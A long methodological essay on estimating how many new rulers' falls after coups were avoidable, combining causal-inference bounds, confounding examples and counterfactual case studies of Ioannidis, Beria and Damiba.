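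A model trained only on texts from before a ruler took power would have no information about his fall. To cover coups from 1950 to 2020, researchers would need a series of such models with different cut-off dates, or one model with an early cut-off that got information about later events only from the files. Later information could still enter through misdated documents, modern introductions to old books, or the examples developers use to train a model to answer questions. Researchers could check for this by asking the model about events after its cut-off date.

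Such a model would have less text to learn from, so it might reason less well. If it were trained mostly on European and American newspapers from before 1960, it would also reflect those newspapers' prejudices about African and Asian officers, and might have learned little about the politics of the officers' armies. These weaknesses would make it a poor judge of what a ruler could have done, even without hindsight.

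The surest protection against hindsight is to make the estimates before anyone knows the outcome. Human coders and ordinary language models could assess each new ruler soon after he takes power, and researchers could score their estimates when the observation window closes. The Cline Center's record averages about five successful coups a year. At that rate, collecting 50 cases would take about ten years, and learning how the last one ended could take up to five more.

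## Comparing rulers who fell with rulers who survived

In an invented example, 200 new rulers take power and 65 fall within three years. A historian studies the 65 and finds that 40, or 62 per cent, had dismissed a popular commander on thin evidence that he was plotting. Before concluding that these dismissals brought many of the 40 down, the historian would need to know how many of the 135 surviving rulers did the same.

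The historian can't tell without looking at the 135 rulers who survived. The table holds the 65 falls fixed and varies only the number of survivors who made the same mistake. The last column shows how many fewer rulers would have fallen if those who made the mistake had fallen at the same rate as those who didn't.

| Survivors who made the mistake | Falls among all who made it | Falls among all who did not | Excess removals |
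|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 135 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 25 of 140 (18%) | 29 (45% of the 65) |
| 60 of 135 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 15 (23%) |
| 83 of 135 | 40 of 123 (33%) | 25 of 77 (32%) | 0 |

If 100 of the survivors had made the mistake, the rulers who made it would have fallen less often than the others (29 per cent compared with 42 per cent). A researcher who studies only failures can't tell these possibilities apart. Treisman's figure of 74 per cent has the same limitation.

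The examples below use the middle row, in which 40 of the 100 rulers who made the mistake fell, compared with 25 of the 100 who did not make it.

### Finding out what survivors did

Researchers could code all 65 rulers who fell but only a random third of those who survived, because leader-exit datasets already show how many survivors there were. The sample of 45 survivors should include about 20 who made the mistake, and multiplying by three gives the full 60. Sampling makes the estimate less precise. If the sample happened to contain 15 such rulers, the excess would look like 33 per cent of removals, and if it contained 25, about 10 per cent.

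Researchers also have to search both groups equally hard for mistakes. Historians write a great deal about why a ruler fell, but they may not mention a dismissal that led to nothing. Suppose researchers find every dismissal by a ruler who fell but miss half of those by survivors. They would conclude that only 70 rulers had made the mistake and that 57 per cent of them fell, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. They would put the excess at 41 per cent of removals, when it is really 23 per cent.

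Differences in time in office can cause the opposite error. A ruler who falls in his second month has had two months to make mistakes, while one who lasts the full three years has had 36. Survivors may therefore have longer lists of mistakes only because they had more time to make them. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each fallen ruler with others who were still in power at the same point in their rule, and counting only the mistakes each had made by then.

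### How many of the falls would not have happened

The *attributable share* of a mistake is the proportion of removals in excess of the number we would expect if nobody had made it. Assume for now that the two groups of 100 rulers were otherwise alike. Then 25 of the 100 rulers who made the mistake would have fallen without it, but 40 fell. The excess is 15 of the 65 removals in both groups, so the attributable share is 23 per cent.

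This doesn't mean that only 15 of the rulers who fell would have survived without the mistake. For that we need the *probability of necessity*, the chance that a ruler who made a mistake and fell would have survived without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, work out what data of this kind can show about it. Call the risk of removal *p* for rulers who made the mistake and *q* for those who did not. If the groups are otherwise alike and *p* is at least as high as *q*, then

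(p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

Here *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.25, so the probability of necessity is between 37.5 and 100 per cent. The range is wide because a mistake can be harmful on average and still save some rulers. Dismissing a commander on thin evidence might provoke a coup by his friends, but it might also stop a coup if he was plotting one. The table shows two possible explanations for the 40 falls among the 100 rulers who made the mistake.

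| | If the mistake never protects | If it does as much harm and good as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall with or without the mistake | 25 | 0 |
| Would fall only with the mistake | 15 | 40 |
| Would survive only with the mistake | 0 | 25 |
| Would survive with or without the mistake | 60 | 35 |

In both columns, 40 rulers fall with the mistake and 25 would fall without it, so comparing the groups cannot show which column is right. Avoiding the mistake would have prevented between 15 and 40 of the 65 falls, or 23 to 62 per cent. In the second column, avoiding it would have prevented 40 falls but brought down 25 rulers who in fact survived, so the attributable share is still only 23 per cent.

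The range narrows to 23 per cent if we assume that the mistake never protects a ruler. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, and epidemiologists often call it "no prevention". The assumption is reasonable for some mistakes, since it is hard to see how carelessly failing to pay the army could save a ruler. It is much less reasonable for dismissals, repression and concessions, which could provoke or prevent a revolt.

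Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure responsible for a harm only if it at least doubled the risk. The mistake in the example raised the risk by a factor of 1.6, so it fails this test. But the test is conservative because it uses only the lower bound. The mistake could have been decisive for most or even all of the 40 rulers.

Chance widens the range further. Sudduth and Bell list 203 rulers who entered by coup between 1950 and 2016, so a real study of coup-makers could include about 200 cases at most. With 100 rulers in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in risk runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points. The attributable share could then be anywhere from about 3 to 43 per cent, even if the groups are alike and the coders make no errors.

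### Several mistakes at once

These figures cover only one mistake, dismissing a commander. Some of the 25 rulers who fell without doing so may have made a different mistake, so the avoidable share could be higher than 62 per cent.

Adding up the attributable shares of different mistakes doesn't solve this. Suppose dismissals never protect rulers, and each of the 15 excess removals also required the same second mistake, such as leaving the commander's friends in charge of the capital's garrison. Avoiding either mistake would have prevented all 15 removals, so each mistake has an attributable share of 23 per cent. But avoiding both would have saved only 15 rulers. If each removal had required the same five mistakes, the shares would add up to 115 per cent.

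The sum can also be too low. Suppose 10 rulers each made two mistakes, either of which would have been enough to bring them down. Avoiding both mistakes would have saved all 10, but avoiding only one would have saved none, so each mistake has a share of zero in these cases.

The avoidable share covers all of a ruler's mistakes together, so to estimate it by comparison, researchers would need a group of rulers who made no serious mistakes. There may be very few such rulers.

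### The same arithmetic for one ruler

Suppose a coder judges that a mistake raised a ruler's risk of removal from 60 to 80 per cent, and the ruler then fell. If such a mistake never saves a ruler who would otherwise have fallen, the probability that he would have survived without it is (80 − 60) / 80, or one quarter. If it sometimes does, the probability could be as high as one half.

The answer is probably below 40 per cent, which was his chance of survival without the mistake, estimated before anyone knew that he would fall. His fall is some evidence that he was more vulnerable than most rulers who looked like him, perhaps because his officers were more disloyal than the records show. The answer would be 40 per cent only if his fall after making the mistake were no evidence about whether he would have survived without it.

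This affects the coding form proposed for Treisman's histories, in which the avoidable share is the average of rulers' chances of surviving if they had taken their best options. That average will probably be too high unless the chances are adjusted for the fact that these rulers fell. Coders who don't know the ending can't make that adjustment, but they can estimate the risk of falling under each option, and researchers can then use those estimates to calculate the bounds.

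A small increase in risk can matter more than a large one. If a mistake raised a secure ruler's risk from 5 to 10 per cent and he fell, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the mistake was decisive. The mistake in the first example added four times as many percentage points, but that ruler would probably have fallen anyway.

### When weak rulers make different choices

Rulers' choices depend partly on how secure they are, so those who make a mistake usually differ in other ways from those who don't. A weak ruler may gamble because he is weak, as Galtieri did when he invaded the Falklands.

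Suppose that 90 of the 200 rulers were weak, and that weak rulers were more likely to panic and dismiss a popular commander.

| | Dismissed the commander | Kept the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rulers | 36 of 60 fell (60%) | 18 of 30 fell (60%) |
| Strong rulers | 4 of 40 fell (10%) | 7 of 70 fell (10%) |
| All rulers | 40 of 100 fell (40%) | 25 of 100 fell (25%) |

The bottom row is the same as before, but now the dismissals don't affect the risk. Weak rulers fell 60 per cent of the time and strong rulers 10 per cent, whether or not they dismissed a commander. The 15 excess removals appear only because the rulers who dismissed a commander were more often weak than those who did not.

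A weak ruler's gamble may not be a mistake. If caution gives him a 20 per cent chance of survival and a gamble gives him 25 per cent, he should gamble, though he will probably fall. A researcher who codes the same act as a mistake for every ruler would misclassify his gamble.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In research separate from her work with Bell, Sudduth finds that leaders do less coup-proofing (making a coup harder to carry out, for example by removing officers or creating rival forces) when the risk of a coup is high. Rulers probably wait until it is safer to act because officers who are able to attempt a coup may do so as soon as a ruler moves against them.

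If so, the rulers who dismissed commanders may already have been safer than the rest. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 would have fallen if they had kept their commanders. The dismissals would then have caused 30 excess removals, or 46 per cent of the 65, and the simple comparison would miss half of those 30. But if the mistake under study were a failure to coup-proof, Sudduth's finding would imply the opposite bias. Rulers who neglected coup-proofing were in more danger anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the harm from neglecting it.

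Tian and Pearl show that when the groups may differ in unknown ways, the observed frequencies are consistent with any probability of necessity from 0 to 100 per cent. Their example, also with invented numbers, is a drug that patients take to relieve symptoms. In a trial that assigns the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take it die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. The drug seems to have caused only one in eight of the deaths among those who took it.

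When patients choose for themselves, however, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who don't. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so the 2 who took it and died would have lived without it. The patients who were going to die had avoided the drug, much as rulers in danger seem to avoid coup-proofing.

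This calculation needs both the trial and the record of what patients chose. Historians have only the record of what rulers chose, because nobody can assign mistakes to rulers at random.

Researchers can still compare rulers who were similar before they made their choices. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring background characteristics can narrow the bounds. In the table of weak and strong rulers, suppose that strength is the only relevant difference between those who dismissed a commander and those who did not. Only 24 of the 60 weak rulers who dismissed a commander would have survived without doing so, so the dismissals were decisive for at most 24 of the 36 who fell. They could have been decisive for all 4 of the strong rulers who dismissed a commander and fell. Avoiding this mistake would therefore have prevented between 0 and 43 per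 cent of the 65 falls, compared with 23 to 62 per cent in the simple comparison.

In a real study, researchers could measure a ruler's strength by how he took power, how much of the army backed him and whether he had already survived a plot. They should use only information from before the decision. For example, if a dismissal causes desertions, counting the ruler as weak because of them would hide part of the harm the dismissal did. Coders could also estimate a ruler's chances after reading his file only up to the day of the decision. But the ruler may have known things that aren't in the file, such as which colonels had stopped returning his calls.

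### Studies of what happens when the leader changes

Economists who study whether leaders matter have a similar problem, because a bad economy can result from a leader's decisions but can also bring him down. Some have looked for cases where the leader changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the country.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken study 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compare the change in economic growth around each death with changes in the same country at other times. Growth shifted unusually sharply when leaders died, and the results imply that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. They find this effect in autocracies but not in democracies, and it is strongest for autocrats with no party or legislature to contest their rule.

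This is good evidence that it matters who the autocrat is, but the study measures economic growth rather than whether rulers keep power. A ruler can make himself safer in ways that harm the economy, such as giving important jobs to loyal but incompetent people. The leaders in the study also kept power until they died, so their deaths don't show who would otherwise have been overthrown. Successors also differ from their predecessors in aims and allies as well as skills, so even a similar study of survival would not separate the effect of strategy from the effects of aims and allies.

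Jones and Olken also looked for changes in civil and foreign wars after these deaths and found nothing unusual, but they warn that wars may be too rare for their sample to reveal an effect. Rulers are also rarely removed, so a study of their survival could easily have the same problem.

A later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009), compares successful assassinations of world leaders with failed attempts between 1875 and 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly a matter of chance, so the countries in the two groups should be similar. *Kill Joy*, a Reason magazine article about an earlier version of the paper, reports 298 attempted and 59 successful assassinations. It says a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt.

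This design measures how a leader's survival affects what happens to the country afterwards. The results show that a small piece of luck can have large political effects, but not how many rulers fall because of luck. A ruler killed by a lucky shot might have prevented the attempt with better security or fewer enemies.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, study all leaders, not only those who died in office. They measure how well the identity of the leader accounts for a country's growth from year to year, then repeat the measurement 1,000 times with the order of each country's leaders shuffled and the length of every tenure unchanged. The real order fitted the growth figures better than all but three of the shuffled ones. If leaders made no difference, it should have fitted no better than a typical shuffled order. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders explain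 about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, but they find little sign of an effect in countries that were always democracies.

Researchers can't use this test to study survival, because it takes as given how long each leader stays in office, which a study of survival has to explain. Berry and Fowler warn that the test can be biased in either direction if the outcome affects who gets replaced, but they find little danger of this for growth. In autocracies, growth one standard deviation above normal went with a chance of leadership change in the following year that was only 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average chance of 5.5 per cent. That is also a reason to doubt that being good for the economy makes a ruler much safer, though the figure covers all autocrats and not just new ones.

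We can know that leaders matter as a group without knowing which of them were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates individual leaders' contributions to growth and finds that few are statistically significant. Likewise, we can't tell from a comparison of the 200 rulers which of them fell because of the mistake.

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, come closer to measuring skill. They study European monarchs between about 1000 and 1800, using ratings of 339 rulers in 13 states by the biologist Frederick Adams Woods, who judged each ruler's mental ability from historians' accounts. Woods also rated how well each state did, so his opinion of a reign may have influenced his opinion of the ruler. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore predict ability from inbreeding, which tends to reduce it. Generations of marriage between relatives had made some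 monarchs much more inbred than others, and the royal families didn't know about this effect when they arranged marriages. Monarchs also inherited their thrones whether or not they were able.

Ottinger and Voigtländer use only the differences in monarchs' ability that inbreeding predicts. They find that an increase of one standard deviation in ability expanded a monarch's territory by 16 per cent and its urban population by 14 per cent. More capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles, so part of what the study measures looks like strategy. But the outcomes measure how the state fared, and a hereditary king starts out much safer than a general who has just taken power.

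Carlos II of Spain shows how far the two can differ. His parents were uncle and niece, and earlier generations had also married relatives, so he was slightly more inbred than a child of siblings would normally be. Woods called him an "imbecile", and Spain declined during his reign, but he remained king from 1665 until he died in 1700.

Ottinger and Voigtländer also find that ability mattered only where a monarch's power was largely unconstrained. A new ruler whose allies can still remove him is constrained in one sense, so his ability might matter less than an established dictator's. But it might matter more, because he has to manage those allies to survive. The study doesn't show which is right, because it measures institutional constraints such as parliaments, which limited what a king could do with his state.

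To isolate the effect of strategy, researchers would need accidents that changed what a ruler did but left the ruler, his allies and his rivals as they were. For example, a warning of a plot might reach one president in time, while a similar warning to another president never arrives. With enough such pairs, historians could estimate how often a warning saves a ruler. These pairs would be hard to find, because a warning that never arrived may have left no trace in the archives.

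## Counterfactual analysis of single cases: Ioannidis, Beria and Damiba

Comparing groups of rulers can show that a mistake raised the risk of removal, but not which rulers would have survived without it. To judge a single case, a historian has to imagine the ruler choosing differently and work out what would have followed. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), Fearon argues that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can look for similar cases where the supposed cause was absent, or imagine the same case without it.

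Many historians distrust the second method. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, notes that E. H. Carr considered counterfactuals parlour games at best. Historians can choose a turning point, guess what would have followed, and reach the conclusion they already held. The method could let a fallen ruler's admirers blame everything on one unlucky decision and his enemies argue that he was doomed.

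### Rules for imagining a different choice

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, drew up rules to limit this freedom, and Levy later revised and extended them. Applied to a ruler's fall, these rules suggest that a historian should name one decision and one feasible alternative, and change as little else as possible. The historian should then work out how the ruler's rivals would have responded and whether the ruler would soon have fallen another way, and only then estimate the ruler's chance of survival.

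The alternative has to be specific. Levy points out that "Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived" could mean that the assassin missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried to kill either of them, and Austria might have reacted differently in each case. But every added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a ruler would have survived only if three things went right, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, his chance of surviving was about 51 per cent.

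Counterfactual analysis suits single decisions better than large conditions such as nationalism, because the imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument takes for granted. Fearon takes this test, called *cotenability*, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Treisman rules out alternatives that require a different past for the same reason.

A dispute about the First World War shows how an argument can fail this test. Stephen Van Evera argued that the war would have been very unlikely if European leaders had not believed so strongly in the advantages of attacking first. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to other wars. In Sagan's view, we can't remove that belief and assume the rest of 1914 would have stayed the same.

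Levy prefers alternatives that a leader came close to choosing. He doesn't count an option as a small change if the leader rejected it because he thought it would do more harm than good. This makes sense for a historian who wants to know how easily events could have gone differently, but it would exclude many mistakes caused by bad information, because a misinformed ruler often rejects the better option after overestimating its harms.

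Fearon's version is more useful for measuring avoidability. He argues that a critic has to show that changing a choice would also have changed something else that affected the outcome, and that it doesn't matter whether the choice had to happen as it did.

Rivals' responses can undo the effect of a better choice. Richard Ned Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a more defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy objects that German leaders could have foreseen this and would have had even more reason to fight before 1917. A plotter might likewise respond to a ruler's precautions by striking sooner.

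Another trigger may also replace the one the historian removes. In 1965, an attack on an American base at Pleiku helped bring about the escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, later said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. A ruler's chance of survival is therefore the chance that the better choice would have prevented this particular fall, multiplied by the chance that nothing else would then have removed him before the observation window ended.

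The percentages below for both chances are illustrative judgements, not frequencies. They are given as wide ranges and were made with knowledge of how each case ended, which blinded coding would avoid. Fearon says that a counterfactual argument rests on general theories and knowledge of the case, and that no formal measure exists of how likely it is to be wrong. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to show how unpredictable history is, then sound almost certain about what would have happened.

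### Ioannidis and the coup in Cyprus

Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of the Greek military police, overthrew the dictator Georgios Papadopoulos in November 1973 because he feared that Papadopoulos would liberalise. He installed another general as president and ruled from behind the scenes. In July 1974 he backed a coup in Cyprus against its president, Archbishop Makarios, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Ioannidis ordered an attack on Turkey, but his commanders refused. Senior officers then handed power to a civilian, Konstantinos Karamanlis, eight months after Ioannidis had seized it.

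Treisman uses this case to show how his coding works. He thinks two mistakes, supporting the coup in Cyprus and ordering an attack on Turkey, "very probably" contributed to the return of democracy. He gives only a "maybe" to a third, the army's killing of at least 34 people when it crushed a student protest in November 1973. An analysis of Ioannidis's fall should leave out the killings, because Papadopoulos was still the ruler when they happened.

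Fearon compares two causes by imagining the case with each present and the other absent. If Ioannidis had backed the coup but not ordered the attack, Turkey would still have landed troops, and he might have lost power over the humiliation. If he had not backed the coup, Turkey would probably not have invaded that July, so he would have had no reason to order an attack. The order was a serious mistake, but he gave it only because of the coup, so the decision to back the coup is the better one to examine.

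Refusing to back the coup is a small change, because Treisman's sources date the decision to only a week or two before the coup. But Ioannidis could not have left Cyprus alone, because on 2 July Makarios had demanded that Greece withdraw the officers who commanded the Cypriot National Guard. Giving in might have angered the hardliners who had helped Ioannidis remove Papadopoulos for being too soft, while refusing would have prolonged the quarrel.

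On one reading, Ioannidis was unpopular but secure before the coup. Western ambassadors believed that the new leaders thought Greeks needed several more years of discipline and did not intend to hold elections. The journalist Laurence Stern, whom Treisman quotes, traces the commanders' revolt to a meeting on 21 July at which an aide announced that Greece would attack on all fronts and the chiefs of the army and air force objected.

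On the other reading, the regime was already failing and Cyprus only affected when it fell. The historian Richard Clogg thinks Ioannidis was desperate for a nationalist triumph to make his regime popular. Prices were rising fast after the 1973 oil shock, and Greece and Turkey were quarrelling over oil rights in the Aegean, so even without Cyprus another crisis might soon have come.

Records from before 15 July, the day of the coup in Cyprus, could help decide between these readings. If senior commanders were already discussing how to remove Ioannidis, he would probably have fallen anyway. If their diaries and the embassies' reports first mention his removal after the Turkish landing, the invasion was probably decisive. The commanders' later memoirs would be weaker evidence, because officers who had served the dictatorship had a motive to claim they had always opposed it.

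The evidence that Ioannidis could have survived seems much stronger for the short term than for the long term. Suppose that refusing to back the coup had a 90 to 95 per cent chance of preventing the July crisis, and that he then had a 70 to 90 per cent chance of lasting the four months remaining in his first year. Multiplying these gives him a roughly 65 to 85 per cent chance of completing that year. If he then had a 40 to 65 per cent chance of lasting another two years, his chance of surviving for three years was about 25 to 55 per cent.

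These figures assume that Ioannidis made the best choice given what he could have found out. In his table for Greece, Treisman asks whether the ruler might have acted optimally given uncertainty, a question missing from his general instructions. He answers "very probably no", because most officers knew that the army was in no condition to attack Turkey. The officers' knowledge is strong evidence of what Ioannidis could have learned by asking them, but weaker evidence of what he believed.

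Ioannidis reportedly told fellow officers that there would be no consequences if they dealt with Makarios quickly and neatly. The United States had restrained Turkey during the Cyprus crises of 1964 and 1967, so he had some reason to expect it to do so again. If he sincerely believed this, he may have backed the coup because of poor information rather than poor reasoning.

Ioannidis had less excuse once Makarios had escaped. On 16 July, he told an American diplomat that his hasty decision might have been stupid, though Treisman warns that he may not have meant it. Three days later, the American envoy Joseph Sisco asked what Greece would do to help restart talks with Turkey, and Ioannidis left after 15 minutes without comment. Even if he had negotiated, he might have lost his position for abandoning the coup he had just backed.

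His chance of lasting a year was therefore perhaps 20 to 60 per cent given what he knew, 65 to 85 per cent given what he could have found out, and 70 to 90 per cent given full knowledge. Full knowledge adds little to what he could have found out, because the officers around him already had the most important information.

The answer also depends on whether the unit of analysis is the regime or the leader. In his summary, Treisman says that agreeing on a plan with the commanders would have improved the regime's odds, if not Ioannidis's own position, but in his table he says it would have improved Ioannidis's odds. The commanders could have saved military rule by removing Ioannidis, in which case his consolidation would still have failed.

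### Beria and the colleagues who feared him

When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors divided the leading posts among themselves. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government, while Lavrentiy Beria took over an enlarged interior ministry that controlled the security police and the Kremlin guards. In the following weeks Beria promoted reforms, including an amnesty that released more than a million prisoners. On 26 June, Nikita Khrushchev, Malenkov and others denounced him at a meeting in the Kremlin, and army officers waiting nearby arrested him. A court sentenced him to death in December, and he was shot.

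Beria never led the state or the government, so his fall after less than four months counts as a failed consolidation only if we include members of ruling groups as well as heads of state.

The obvious concession for Beria would have been to give up the police. Malenkov, one of the men who removed him, seems to have considered forcing a version of this on him without arresting him. Malenkov's draft notes for the meeting on 26 June propose taking away Beria's ministry and his post as deputy premier, and making him minister for the oil industry.

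But Beria had good reason to refuse, because neither side could credibly commit to a deal. As long as he controlled the police, his colleagues could not trust him not to use that power against them. Once he gave it up, he could not have trusted them to leave him alone, because his part in Stalin's terror gave them plenty to charge him with. The army might have been strong enough to enforce a deal, but its commanders disliked him and were unlikely to protect him.

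Accepting the oil ministry would also have ended Beria's power, even if his colleagues had kept their word. The concession most likely to reassure them would therefore still have been a failed consolidation. It might count as a success if the question were whether he could have escaped execution, but the avoidable share concerns whether he could have stayed in power.

Coalition theory gives this reading some support. In the earlier example, three weaker officers could expel a stronger colleague, whatever pact he offered to one or two of them. Malenkov had been close to Beria but joined the others against him. The model fits what happened, but we can't infer from it how strong Beria was.

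Other historians might put more weight on Beria's mistakes. He alarmed party leaders by using his ministry to gather information on officials in western Ukraine and by intervening in policy far beyond policing. In a letter to Malenkov from prison, he admitted that he had been rude to Khrushchev and the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, during a discussion of Germany. He also seems not to have known about the plot, although he ran the secret police. Khrushchev later wrote that Anastas Mikoyan, another leader, had thought Beria could still work with the leadership, so some of Beria's colleagues may have been open to a compromise.

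A third reading is that Khrushchev wanted to remove a rival and would have done so however Beria behaved. Khrushchev later outmanoeuvred Malenkov too, which fits this reading. But Malenkov stayed in the leadership for two years after losing the premiership in 1955, and he was not killed when he was expelled. By then, no single member of the leadership controlled the police as Beria had. This suggests that control of the police made the conflict with Beria unusually dangerous, though Khrushchev may instead have felt more secure by 1955.

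Beria's enemies produced much of the evidence against him. At a Central Committee meeting in July 1953, speakers described the danger he had posed, but they were justifying an arrest they could not undo. Khrushchev's memoirs also justify the arrest, and they exaggerate his own courage. Beria wrote his apologetic letters when he was trying to save his life.

Documents from before the arrest would be more informative. An order showing that Beria was preparing to move against his colleagues would support the view that they struck because power was about to shift towards him. Notes showing that several of them seriously considered demoting him until the last day would weaken the view that they thought only his arrest could make them safe. But the plotters had good reason not to write anything down.

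Beria's estimated chance of survival varies greatly across the three standards of knowledge. He apparently saw no threat, so with what he knew, he could at best have acted more cautiously, which might have given him about a 5 to 25 per cent chance of staying in the leadership for a year. If he had inquired, he might have learned that Malenkov was wavering, but only a few people knew of the plan and they talked in person, so the range rises only to 15 to 50 per cent.

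With full knowledge, Beria's chance of success might have been 40 to 75 per cent. The arrest depended on surprise, because his own ministry guarded the Kremlin. But even if he had known of the plan and stopped it, the rest of the leadership and much of the army would still have opposed him.

### Damiba and the war he had promised to win

Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president of Burkina Faso, Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, on 24 January 2022. Jihadist groups had been fighting the state for years, and many soldiers blamed Kaboré for sending them into battle without enough supplies. Damiba promised to restore security and said in April that he would report on his progress in five months. In June a mediator for ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, said the government controlled only 60 per cent of the country.

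On 26 September, jihadists ambushed a convoy taking supplies to the besieged town of Djibo and killed more than two dozen soldiers. Four days later, officers led by Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who had reportedly supported Damiba's own coup, announced that they had removed him. He resigned on 2 October and went to Togo.

Damiba could perhaps have accepted proposals to reorganise the army. In the statement they read on television, Traoré's group said they had repeatedly asked him to concentrate on security, and that he had rejected such proposals and kept the command structure that had failed under Kaboré. If this is true, the counterfactual requires only a small change, because he had already been offered the option. But the officers had just carried out a coup, so they had a strong motive to say that they had tried everything else first.

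Accepting the proposals might also have created new enemies, because a reorganisation takes power from some officers. Those who lost commands in Ouagadougou, the capital, could have turned on Damiba. A historian who calls his refusal a decisive mistake would have to show that the proposals would have satisfied the units that later revolted without provoking other, equally dangerous units.

Some people would say that the war made Damiba's fall almost inevitable. He had justified his coup by promising security, which no government could have restored in eight months, and the coup had shown other officers that they could remove a president who disappointed them. The army was already divided between officers in the capital and units at the front. Better protection for the convoy on 26 September might only have delayed his fall, since a bomb had killed 35 civilians in a convoy from Djibo earlier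 that month.

Two survivors count against the strongest version of this argument. Traoré inherited the same war and army, and he was still in power three years later, although the fighting had not eased and his government said it had foiled several plots. Assimi Goïta, who seized full control of neighbouring Mali in May 2021, also lasted more than three years while fighting jihadists.

These cases show that the war did not bring down every ruler, but it may still have made a fall much more likely. The political scientist Sekhon makes the same distinction about Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes criticised the claim by pointing to countries that had faced threats without a revolution. Sekhon argues that her criticism works if Skocpol meant that threats always lead to a revolution, but that Geddes's data support Skocpol if she meant only that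 threats make one more likely.

Traoré may also have started from a stronger position than Damiba. He had support from soldiers at the front and from crowds in the capital who wanted closer ties with Russia, and he could blame his predecessor for earlier defeats. He may have been lucky too. To learn more from the comparison, historians would need to know how the units that removed Damiba behaved towards each man before September 2022.

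The date the plot began would be especially useful evidence. If Traoré's group had been planning since the summer, the ambush probably gave them an opportunity rather than a motive. If they decided to act only in the four days after the ambush, Damiba might have stayed in power had the convoy got through. Dated copies of the reorganisation proposals would show whether he received them, and records of pay and supplies might show whether he could have afforded to carry them out.

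The ambush is also hard to classify. It was bad luck for Damiba if nobody on his side could have learned of it in advance. But the attackers knew their plans, so the ambush was avoidable with full knowledge.

An assessment of whether Damiba's fall was avoidable should focus on the choices he made before Traoré's troops were on the streets, not on his resignation. Religious and community leaders who mediated said that he stepped down to prevent bloodshed. Treisman does not assume that rulers always put power first, and says that giving it up for that reason is not a mistake.

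If the officers' statement is accurate, Damiba knew of their complaints, and the best choice based on what he knew might have given him a 15 to 45 per cent chance of lasting a year. He could have held an inquiry to find out how close each unit was to revolt, which might have raised his chance to 25 to 60 per cent. With full knowledge of both the plot and the ambush, his chance might have been 45 to 80 per cent. All three ranges are wide because most of the evidence so far comes from journalists and from the people who overthrew him.

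### From three cases to a sample

The table gives ranges for a three-year window, which are lower because each ruler would have had more time to lose power for another reason. They are also less certain. Levy warns that predictions become less reliable as the chain of events gets longer.

| Chance of lasting three years with the best choice | Given what he knew | Given what he could have found out | Given full knowledge |
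|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | 10–40% | 25–55% | 30–60% |
| Beria | 0–15% | 5–35% | 15–50% |
| Damiba | 5–30% | 10–40% | 15–50% |

The categories apply to all three rulers, but how each case is classified depends on which decision the historian starts from. Ioannidis made a foreign policy mistake if the analysis starts with the coup in Cyprus. If it starts in November 1973, he took over an unpopular regime and later gambled because he was weak. Beria's fall looks more like a commitment failure if the analysis starts when he took control of the police, and more like a failure to detect a plot if it starts in June 1953.

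Starting the analysis earlier gives the ruler more options, which could make his fall look more avoidable, but it also makes the estimate less reliable. If we go back far enough, Damiba's best option may have been not to seize power at all. A study of failed consolidations should exclude that option, because its subject is what rulers could have done after taking power. Coders should also examine several decisions in each case, at dates chosen the same way for every ruler, so that they can't just pick the most famous blunder.

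We cannot estimate the avoidable share from these three cases, because the result depends on which cases we choose. If we use a one-year window and judge each ruler by what he could have found out, their ranges average 35 to 65 per cent. Replacing Beria with General Galtieri, whose illustrative range was 60 to 90 per cent, would raise the average to 50 to 78 per cent.

Historians also tend to choose cases that make good stories. Ioannidis's fall is well known partly because his mistake was spectacular, and Treisman may have picked it for his worked example because the evidence was unusually clear. A president whose colleagues quietly replaced him after five months attracts less attention. Relying on famous cases could make the avoidable share look too high if writers prefer blunders, or too low if they prefer doomed leaders.

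A better study would begin with a complete list of takeovers and choose failures from it at random. The researchers would have to fix the observation window beforehand and decide whether to count people like Beria. If such people count, the list must include members of juntas and collective leaderships, whom leader datasets mostly omit. It must also include rulers like Juan Pereda, who held power too briefly to appear in some datasets.

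The researchers should keep a ruler in the sample even if his records are poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 120 failures are well documented and 80 are not. Coders study 20 from each group and estimate that the average chance that a failure was avoidable is 50 per cent in the well-documented group and 30 per cent in the other. The estimate for all 120 is about 37 per cent, because the poorly documented group is twice as large. A study that kept only the well-documented cases would report 50 per cent. For some rulers, coders may only be able to place the chance between 10 and 90 per cent, but recording that range is better than leaving those rulers out.

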